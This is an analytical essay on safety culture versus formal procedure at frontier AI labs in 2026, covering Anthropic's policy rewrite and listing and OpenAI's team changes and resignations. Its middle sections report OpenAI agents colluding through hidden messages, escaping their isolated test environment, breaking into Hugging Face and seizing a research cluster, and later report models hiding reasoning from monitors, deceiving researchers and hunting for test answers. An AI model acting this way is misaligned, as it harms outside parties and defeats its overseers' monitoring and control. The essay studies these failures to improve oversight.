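Anthropic's main reason for the change was that it cannot control the total risk alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that its models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and everyone else's carry 5%. If Anthropic stops, its 1% disappears, but the total risk still increases if the risk from the others rises above about 6%. That might happen because less careful companies take over its customers, or because it can no longer do safety research that they would have used. The argument depends on how much the rivals' risk would rise, which nobody has measured, and a company that wants to keep going has an interest in believing the rise would be large. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

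The new policy partly guards against this temptation. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must also explain how it made the comparison.

Anthropic is still committed to waiting in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, and Anthropic must match their precautions before going ahead. Neither situation applies in the ordinary case, where a few labs are close together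 and some of them are careless.

### What the old policy cost, by its drafters' account

Anthropic (2026) reported, when it announced version 3.0 of the policy, that the previous two years had shown both benefits and shortcomings. One benefit, it said, was that public deadlines acted as a "forcing function", making teams finish safety work that commercial priorities would otherwise have pushed aside. It designed the new roadmap to keep that effect. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system meant to find ways round its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them.

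One shortcoming was rigidity. Anthropic came to think it was a mistake to list safeguards for models it had not yet built. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an important threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that such judgements were becoming harder and "more subjective than we would like".

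This is a real weakness of thresholds set in advance, and conviction does not fix it. Someone who sincerely believes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier has even more reason to read an ambiguous result as a pass. Instead of dropping the consequence, Anthropic could have kept it and had someone else judge the result, as the Navy does when independent auditors inspect a submarine.

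Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic dropped its commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was wrong and prefers ambitious goals. Thezvi notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. In Anthropic's defence, it had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might if rivals made no similar promises. But a commitment gives only modest protection if the company can rewrite it after finding it inconvenient, even if it explains the change openly.

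### Did strong belief go with fewer rules?

Anthropic wrote a formal policy two years after its founding, when it was still small and its founders almost certainly shared a view of the danger. It has kept adding procedures since. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, the board hears about these reports every quarter, and an outside party reviews the company's compliance about once a year. xAI, where the safety culture seems to have been much weaker, wrote down far less. The lab with the apparently stronger safety culture therefore also had more formal process, much as informal and formal control occurred together in the firms that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Mintzberg's claim, though two companies that differ in almost everything else are very weak evidence.

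The most likely reason is that people who worry about a danger write rules about it. A believer at Anthropic in 2023 had reason to write rules, because they could bind the company later, when it might be under more pressure, and give other labs something to copy. Anthropic says setting an example was one of its aims. Mintzberg said little about rules that members write because they don't trust their own future judgement.

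Some of the procedures also depend on belief to work. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report unredacted, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Only employees who care will read the report closely and object, so the rule and the culture look like complements here.

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has had more procedures than in 2023, but those procedures can stop it in fewer cases. The company now promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its commitments do not cover, and whether it pauses depends on its leaders' judgement. Anthropic has therefore moved some way towards relying on culture for the most important decision, whether to pause, as Mintzberg thought committed organisations could. It is too early to say whether that was wise.

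The first evidence came on 30 November 2026, when Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company's policy allows it to pause for reasons outside its written commitments, so the announcement alone does not show whether a rule or a conviction led to the pause. Pausing general release is also a smaller step than stopping training, and Amodei can end a voluntary pause as easily as he began it.

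### Growth and the stock market

One change at Anthropic fits Mintzberg's prediction that missionary organisations turn into closed systems as they grow. Until July 2026, its policy required it to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy required it to share the complete reports with at least 200 people and a lightly redacted version with everyone else. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth".

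The order of events fits Mintzberg's theory less well, because Anthropic wrote its rules while the early enthusiasm was fresh and a founder was still in charge. Its growth may be pushing it towards the closed system, while its dependence on experts may be pushing it towards meritocracy, and the theory allows for either.

Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*, and they started trading on 19 November. The Associated Press called the offering, at about $81 billion, the biggest ever. On the day of the listing, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The pause in releases came 11 days after the listing, so going public did not make the company abandon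 caution at once.

Anthropic has been a public company for only two and a half weeks, however, which is too short a time to test a theory about how organisations age. A listed company has to disclose material risks and answer to shareholders, so Anthropic will probably write more procedures whatever its staff believe. Mintzberg's theory also predicts more formal control whether shareholders dominate the company or leave it to its administrators, so we could not tell from an increase in rules which had happened. A better sign would be whether Anthropic adopts and keeps rules that cost it money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company is working on a policy about how fast AI development should go, which will give it an early chance to accept or avoid an expensive limit.

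The listing also changes what we can infer about the people who work at Anthropic. Thezvi observed that xAI's staff became freer to leave once they exchanged their shares for SpaceX stock. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, those who stay will need the salary less, which makes their commitment a little easier to believe. But some may stay for shares they have yet to receive, and some of the most worried may leave, as one researcher already did in September.

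### Colleagues who are not people

Mintzberg assumed that people do an organisation's work, which is quickly ceasing to be true at Anthropic. According to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and check the work instead of writing the code themselves. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

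Mintzberg did not write about such an organisation and nobody seems to have studied one, so the consequences for his argument have to be inferred. Claude is not a recruit who wants to belong, so making Anthropic's engineers more careful does not directly make Claude more careful. Their culture can still affect Claude indirectly, through the behaviour they reward in training and how carefully they check its work. But if an engineer spends as many hours on code as in 2024 and has 45 times as much of it, each line gets about a forty-fifth of the attention, and even a very conscientious person will miss things at that rate.

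Anthropic tries to give its models values by training Claude on a published constitution, which describes the character and priorities it wants the model to have. This somewhat resembles indoctrination in Mintzberg's neutral sense. If the training works, every copy of the model gets the values at once, far faster than any company could socialise thousands of new employees. Testing whether it has worked is harder, because the training may have taught the model only to give the right answers. A lab therefore does not yet have good reason to stop checking its models in the way that committed colleagues might stop checking one another.

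The policy includes plans for more checking. Anthropic intends to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. An AI reviewer can read far more code than a person can, but if the reviewer and the author are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots.

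## Can formal process work where the culture does not support it?

OpenAI has had a written safety framework since December 2023, and several people who worked on safety there have left, blaming its culture. If they are right, OpenAI is nearly the reverse of Mintzberg's committed organisation, with plenty of procedures and too little shared belief behind them.

Jan Leike made the best-known complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute".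 However strongly its members believed in their work, they could not do it without computing power that other people allocated. In a reply quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's leaders wrote that they did not know when they would reach their safety bar for releases and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

### The teams that OpenAI closed

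When Superalignment's leaders left, OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across the company. A successor called Mission Alignment lasted 16 months, until February 2026, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lasted longer. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* dates the team's creation to December 2023 and describes repeated leadership changes. OpenAI broke up the team in the summer of 2026.

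A company can close a team and still care as much about the team's work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that senior staff in existing teams took over Preparedness's duties, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody seemed to have lost a job. A specialist who sits with the engineers may hear about a problem sooner than one in a separate department. The drawback, as The Next Web points out, is that no single team now has a view of all the risks.

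Experienced people were also leaving. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and two former leaders of safety teams among recent departures. When the people and teams responsible for safety keep changing, an engineer with a safety concern may struggle to find out whom to tell.

### Agents in another company's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff were testing the models' hacking ability at the time, partly to decide which safeguards a release would need. The accident therefore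 happened during a safety procedure.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But the agents found a way to leave one another messages in shared internal software, and then to reach the internet through it. Agents that were stuck on a test looked for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
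| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the shared software, causing an outage | Security staff closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the software and let the tests resume |
| 8–12 July | Restored their messages and internet access, then broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in |
| 13–18 July | Turned to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
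| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI staff followed up a security alert, began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and went public |

Some agents read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Another hesitated because the attack seemed to be outside its task, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The refusals did not stop the others. The agents had no channel for reporting the activity, and OpenAI does not report that any of them alerted a person.

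### The safeguards OpenAI already had

Staff had tested the isolated environment before they used it, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran on many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be a little generous because it is for the monitor OpenAI had by late August, after improving its monitoring with the incident in mind.

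OpenAI also tested its research model without protections that it gives its customers. When the company later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

The test itself was part of the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for stopping when they were stuck, might have prevented much of the trouble without a monitor. OpenAI is now training its models to stop in such cases.

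### What changed afterwards

Besides holding back its largest planned run, OpenAI paused some other training for two weeks. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The company now requires its monitor to be running whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or testing. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

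In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models, then paused training of its most advanced models again. It had disclosed other cases of its agents exceeding their instructions, such as visiting government websites without authorisation. These disclosures don't necessarily mean that the new safeguards failed, because OpenAI was also searching old records and some of the activity dated from before July.

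On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI's new head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, but the Journal called it a cancellation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* confirmed that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model.

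This is the best evidence that OpenAI's approach can work. Researchers objected before the public had the model, and the company accepted their objection. But it announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure to look careful. It had also just released three other models, so it probably gave up less by holding back a fourth than it would have by holding back the first.

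### Robinson's case against the culture

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he knew the formal process well. He resigned and argued in The Atlantic on 3 October that OpenAI's culture was broken. He repeated the charge a week later in an NPR interview, Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his main argument that OpenAI looks for problems by trial and error and improves its safeguards in response, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He thinks those failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable.

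Robinson says that new rules and laws are not enough, but he wants more process as well as a stronger safety culture. He wants labs to resemble nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. Such places have more written procedure than any AI lab.

He also wants different staff. He says that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague who had experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Mintzberg would call this a gap in the standardisation of skills. An engineer who has worked in a reactor control room has practised habits that she would not get from a rulebook or from sincere concern about AI. But those habits, like SUBSAFE's methods, might carry over to AI only in part.

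Robinson says he did not change OpenAI from the inside because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. This suggests that they did care about safety. Lack of time can look much like lack of conviction from outside, but a company that lacked only time could improve matters by launching less often, without changing what anyone believed.

He is one former employee, and he has hired a public relations firm, though he says the decision to speak was his alone. In his favour, he is criticising a process he helped to run and had reason to defend. Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that also accuses OpenAI of abandoning its early commitment to safety. The investigation draws partly on notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs a competitor.

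### The defence of trial and error

OpenAI releases models in small steps, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The usual argument is that nobody can foresee in a laboratory everything people will do with a model, and that gradual release reveals problems while they are still fairly minor and gives everyone else time to adjust. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this, because the protections OpenAI had developed for its public products worked much better than those in a test that no customer ever saw.

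The safest industries learned from failure too. The US Navy set up SUBSAFE only after it lost the Thresher, and airlines owe much of their safety record to investigations of past crashes. Openness about failures helps others learn from them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation after the attack and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

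Trial and error reduces total harm only if a lab learns fast enough that failures become rarer faster than they become more severe. Suppose a lab has ten failures in one year, each doing one unit of harm, and learns enough to have only five the next year. If its new models make each failure three times as harmful, total harm still rises from 10 to 15. Trial and error also doesn't help with a failure that nobody can undo. Robinson's objection is therefore much stronger for future models than for the early versions of ChatGPT.

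OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied to Robinson that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring. Robinson had complained about culture, but nearly all of these improvements are processes. That is understandable, because a company can show that it has added a monitor much more easily than it can show that its staff have changed their habits.

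### Why didn't the safeguards stop it?

The simplest explanation for the incident is a gap in the rules. OpenAI has not said that anyone broke a rule by running the tests without the monitor. If the gap was the only problem, extending the monitor should mostly fix it, whatever the staff believe.

But somebody had decided where to use the monitor first, and OpenAI's strongest protections were on products that customers use, with fewer on its internal tests. A company that thought danger began mainly at release would make this choice, but so might a careful company that wanted to protect the most people first. The framework may have contributed, because it requires safeguards for a High model only before release. Perrow's point about premises applies here, since staff who learned about danger from the framework could easily have come to see the laboratory as safe.

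The warning in late May is harder to explain as a gap in coverage, because people did see something. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI cleared the agents' message board after the July outage, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training. OpenAI later wrote that it had wiped the messages only as a side effect of rebuilding the software, and that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board. This later account is more detailed, but also more favorable to the people in charge. If the leaders did know about the board, they repeated the mistake of NASA's engineers, who took a flight with less damage as proof of a repair. If they didn't, the information had not reached them from another team, and a better escalation rule could have helped.

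Alternatively, the process may have worked, but late. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the company was stricter with its next models. While breaking up the team built to make such judgements, OpenAI still reported that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold, so the procedure did not depend entirely on that team. But some of the restraint may have come from staff conviction. More than 1,100 employees of four AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter.

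These explanations overlap, because some procedures need much more support from the culture than others. An automatic alarm goes off whether or not anyone cares. A rule that tells staff to escalate worrying behaviour does little if they don't recognise it as worrying, or if they expect their colleagues to resent the delay. The new 30-minute rule is somewhere in between, because it makes stopping the default, but a tired engineer who wants the run to finish can still decide the alarm is false.

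OpenAI probably has most of the evidence needed to tell the explanations apart. Messages from late May would show whether the team that saw the agents' activity had nobody to report it to, thought it was normal, or reported it and got no answer. Earlier records would show whether anyone had asked to monitor internal tests and whether managers refused because of cost. Evidence of whether staff felt free to object would also help, particularly since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

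The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would be just as informative. If the model failed a test whose pass mark OpenAI had set beforehand, the formal process stopped it. If it passed every required test but researchers objected, they did something the process would not have done by itself.

An auditor could test whether pressure to release affects how staff apply the 30-minute rule by comparing the alerts they dismissed shortly before launches with those they dismissed at quieter times. A higher share of real alerts in the pre-launch group would suggest that it does.

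## Do technical staff resist a safety ethos, the procedures, or neither?

An engineer who dismisses an alert too quickly before a launch may be short of time or may find safety rules a nuisance. Mintzberg, by contrast, thought that rule writers and experts have reason to resist a strong shared belief because it reduces the rule writers' influence and the experts' standing. Disliking the rules is a separate matter, since someone can care a great deal about safety and still loathe the forms, or fill in every form without caring about safety.

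### Rule writers who want a stronger culture

Few people at a frontier lab write rules for a living, and only a handful have spoken publicly. Those who have don't seem to think their colleagues believe in safety too strongly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, asked for a stronger culture when he resigned. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, replaced specific commitments with ambitious goals. An analyst trying to protect his influence would be unlikely to start by loosening his own rules, though the rewrite also created more reports.

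OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 offers a little more evidence. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had been working across companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. Helping to draw up commitments that other people's work must meet is close to what Mintzberg's analysts do. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that communications about their dismissal had chilled a culture in which people spoke freely and disagreed openly about safety. They defended a formal commitment as well as that culture, urging OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

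OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it dismissed them. The company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what they had disclosed. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

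Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company may enforce the rule more strictly against people whose message it dislikes. Even on OpenAI's account, the policy they broke protected the company's information, so the case gives no reason to think technical staff resist safety reviews.

In some workplaces, analysts do have the interest that Mintzberg described. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) describes the NUMMI car plant in California, where assembly workers timed and analysed their own jobs and wrote down the best methods with their supervisors. The plant eliminated its methods engineers, who would have done this work in a traditional factory. An analyst there had good reason to worry about committed workers, although the workers took over writing the rules and did not replace them with belief.

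An AI lab that relied on trust alone would not need rule writers, but an ethos that made colleagues read their reports and take their thresholds seriously would give them more influence. Robinson wanted more layers of protection as well as a better culture, and his own kind of work would have gained from both. The few visible cases count against Mintzberg's 1983 claim, but in none of them did colleagues propose dropping a review because everyone could be trusted, which is when the claim is most likely to hold.

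### Do eminent researchers guard their rank?

Some of the most senior scientists at AI labs have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on slowing AI development. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and several of Anthropic's founders. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures. This is evidence against the idea that experts resist a safety ethos because it threatens their status, since we would then expect junior staff to sign public warnings about AI and their most distinguished colleagues to stay away.

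However, signing required little of them, because the letter asks a government to act and does not commit anyone to delaying a model. The letter says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This may be true, but a chief scientist also has an interest in believing it. Mintzberg's 1984 argument was also about equality, and a famous researcher can be frightened of AI and still expect the final say. To test the argument, we would need cases in which a junior employee's worry conflicted with a senior employee's judgement.

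Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the nearest public example. Coxon had spent three years building models, not working on a safety team. At OpenAI and then Anthropic, he worked on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. In a statement reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

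Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

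Hubinger publicly sided with Coxon, a junior critic, which a senior scientist guarding his rank would probably not do. But Coxon had already resigned, so Hubinger gave up no authority over any decision by agreeing with him. Hubinger's standing also rests on his knowledge of AI safety. Mintzberg assumed that expertise and ideology compete as sources of status, but at a lab with a safety mission, someone can be an expert in the subject of that ideology. Mintzberg's claim might hold better for an eminent researcher whose reputation depends on making models more capable.

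Mintzberg's view that experts feel little loyalty to their employer fits the labs well. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before leaving the industry. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI over its priorities, now works at Anthropic. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, and argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. All three seem more loyal to a cause than to a company, so a lab that recruits such people for their convictions can also lose them over those convictions.

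### When people accept a safety rule

In a study of an American gypsum company published in 1954, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner found that workers and managers both accepted safety rules because both could see that the rules served them. He called this representative bureaucracy. He called a rule punishment-centred when it gave one side the right to penalise the other over something they disagreed about, such as taking company property home. A mock rule was one that everybody ignored, like the no-smoking rules of the time.

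Lab staff won't necessarily accept safety rules, because those rules mostly protect strangers. They will see the point of a review only if they believe that the model could hurt someone. Staff at one lab could therefore welcome a review, while staff at another feel policed by the same one. Adler and Borys add that the rule itself can create or remove the conflict. A clumsy review might set researchers against managers even where both care about safety.

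Gouldner's mock rules are also a reason not to take a lack of complaints as acceptance, because people have no need to resist a procedure that nobody applies. Some surgeons may have been content with a checklist that they left to a nurse. If engineers at an AI lab never complain about release reviews, the reviews may be excellent, or they may never constrain anyone.

Adler and Borys tried to explain why people regard some rules as good and others as bad. They thought researchers had paid too much attention to how much formalisation (written rules, procedures and instructions) an organisation has, and too little to its type. Enabling formalisation helps people master their work, for example by recording what earlier colleagues learned. Coercive formalisation forces effort and compliance from people managers do not trust.

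They saw both types in companies they studied. At one, engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like a contract. Managers said this left a trail for auditors. The workers thought it let their superiors avoid blame, and quietly found ways around the procedures. At another company, the product development manual paired each blank form with the best past example, and design teams competed to get their work into the next edition.

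Adler and Borys list four features that separate the types. The table applies them to an invented procedure for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

| Feature | Coercive version | Enabling version |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The tester must submit the score even if the software has failed. | She can fix the fault, record what she changed and run the test again. |
| Internal transparency | The form asks for a score and nothing else. | The form explains what the threshold is for and includes a good past report. |
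| Global transparency | The tester never hears what the reviewers decided. | She can read their reasons and see where her result fitted in. |
| Flexibility | The software dictates each step. | The software advises, and she can depart from its advice for a stated reason. |

A tester with the enabling version would have been more likely to notice the cut-off answers in the invented release decision described earlier. But under pressure to launch, she might misuse the freedom it gives her by searching hard for faults when a score is too high and not looking for any when it is comfortably low. Some safety procedures also exist to stop people from doing what they want, and a release review that never made anyone wait would be nearly useless.

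The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is quite coercive by this standard, but its annual training teaches everyone the reasons for the rules. A lab could similarly set hard limits on the managers who want to release a model, explain the reasons for those limits clearly, and give testers more freedom to investigate.

The distinction also bears on whether rules and culture are substitutes. Adler and Borys describe coercive procedures as a substitute for commitment, and enabling ones as tools that committed people can use in their work. In the earlier equation, d would be negative for coercive rules and positive for enabling ones. This could partly explain why studies that measure only the amount of formal control disagree. However, the difference in sign is partly true by definition, because Adler and Borys sort procedures by whether their designers trusted the people who would use them.

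A review of older research gives some support to the idea that technical people dislike rules. Many sociologists found that scientists and engineers want a great deal of autonomy, and argued that formal procedures weaken their commitment. But a 1981 study of technical professionals had mixed results. Those who worked under more formal procedures faced more conflicting demands but were less confused about what their job was. The second effect was larger, so on balance they felt less alienated. A later study of a broader group of professionals found that formal procedures went with less of both conflict and confusion.

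Adler and Borys suggest that engineers may well prefer fewer rules in general but welcome the ones that help with the routine parts of their work. Frontier research has routine parts too. Nobody can write a procedure for inventing a better way to train a model, but a good procedure for running the same 100 test questions on each new version would save a researcher time.

### How product teams received responsible-AI reviews

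The closest studies of how technical staff respond to such procedures come from ordinary technology companies, where responsible-AI staff try to prevent harms such as bias and breaches of privacy. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed these staff. The staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, where managers rewarded what they could measure and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff relied on, and raising a problem could be a personal risk. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who do or encounter this work. They still found limited training, uneven support from employers and too few methods that fit into daily work.

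*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes something closer to open resistance. A technology organisation wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes, and the researchers set out to improve its templates, checklists and audits. They soon found a more pressing problem: many of the intended users felt little connection to these tools and resisted taking part. The researchers then tried to engage the sceptics with memorable stories, which is roughly how Mintzberg thought a culture spreads. They had sat in on meetings and talked with developers, but they formally interviewed only five people, two who championed the process and three data scientists. This evidence shows that such resistance exists but not how common it is.

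The title also suggests that the objection was not to responsibility itself. A data scientist can agree that AI should be fair and still think her own model raises no fairness issue. She may be right if the model predicts when a machine needs oil. People at a frontier lab have less excuse to think their models raise no safety issues, but they can still wrongly think so about a particular stage of the work. OpenAI may have left its hacking tests unmonitored because it saw them as safety work and didn't think they needed safeguards themselves.

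*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) gives a more hopeful picture of product managers, who decide what a product should do and help decide when it is ready. About 80% of those surveyed said they had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice, even though their companies gave them little incentive to. Some had started with informal habits, such as checking whether a model's output seemed sensible, which their companies later turned into required tools or structured reviews. But the figures are self-reported, and a single practice, such as taking a training course, was enough to count. 43% had taken a course, while 30% had tested for bias.

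These studies suggest that many product teams agree with the ethos in principle but follow only the parts of the procedures that take little effort. At a company that makes shopping software, the result may be a mildly unfair product. The same attitude would be harder to forgive at a frontier lab, but the studies don't show whether it is common there, because lab staff may care more and reviewers may have more power.

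### What did the critics of 2026 object to?

Almost everyone who protested publicly at the labs in 2026 wanted more caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

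This is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that senior people worry most. Coxon's account may explain the difference. He wrote that he heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they softened for the press. A leader can fear the technology and still decide that a rival's version would be worse. An employee who watches the next launch go ahead can't easily tell that leader from one who doesn't understand the danger.

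Most of these people were asking their companies to live up to an ethos the companies profess. Anthropic accepted that standard in its reply to Mills. A spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Dario Amodei announced the pause in releasing advanced models. The staff's worries may have contributed to the pause, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

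Coxon shared Anthropic's belief that AI could be catastrophic but rejected its belief that a careful company should therefore try to stay in front. If that second belief is part of Anthropic's ethos, then he did resist the ethos. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A sincere and widely shared safety culture can still contain a reason to keep developing AI. Mintzberg's argument does not allow for this when it treats strong belief as a safe replacement for rules.

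Some criticism of the procedures also comes from the people who are most worried. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors that read it. One researcher told her that once models are smart enough to trick people, many of the existing methods "go out the window". A manager might mistake a researcher's complaint that the monitoring is worthless for impatience with safety rules, when the researcher wants stricter ones.

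### The staff who don't make the news

This record has a large gap on resistance to procedures. A researcher who resigns to warn about extinction gets an article in Fortune, but an engineer who finds release reviews tedious has no reason to resign and would look bad if she complained in public. She can often spend less time on the reviews by doing the paperwork quickly and badly.

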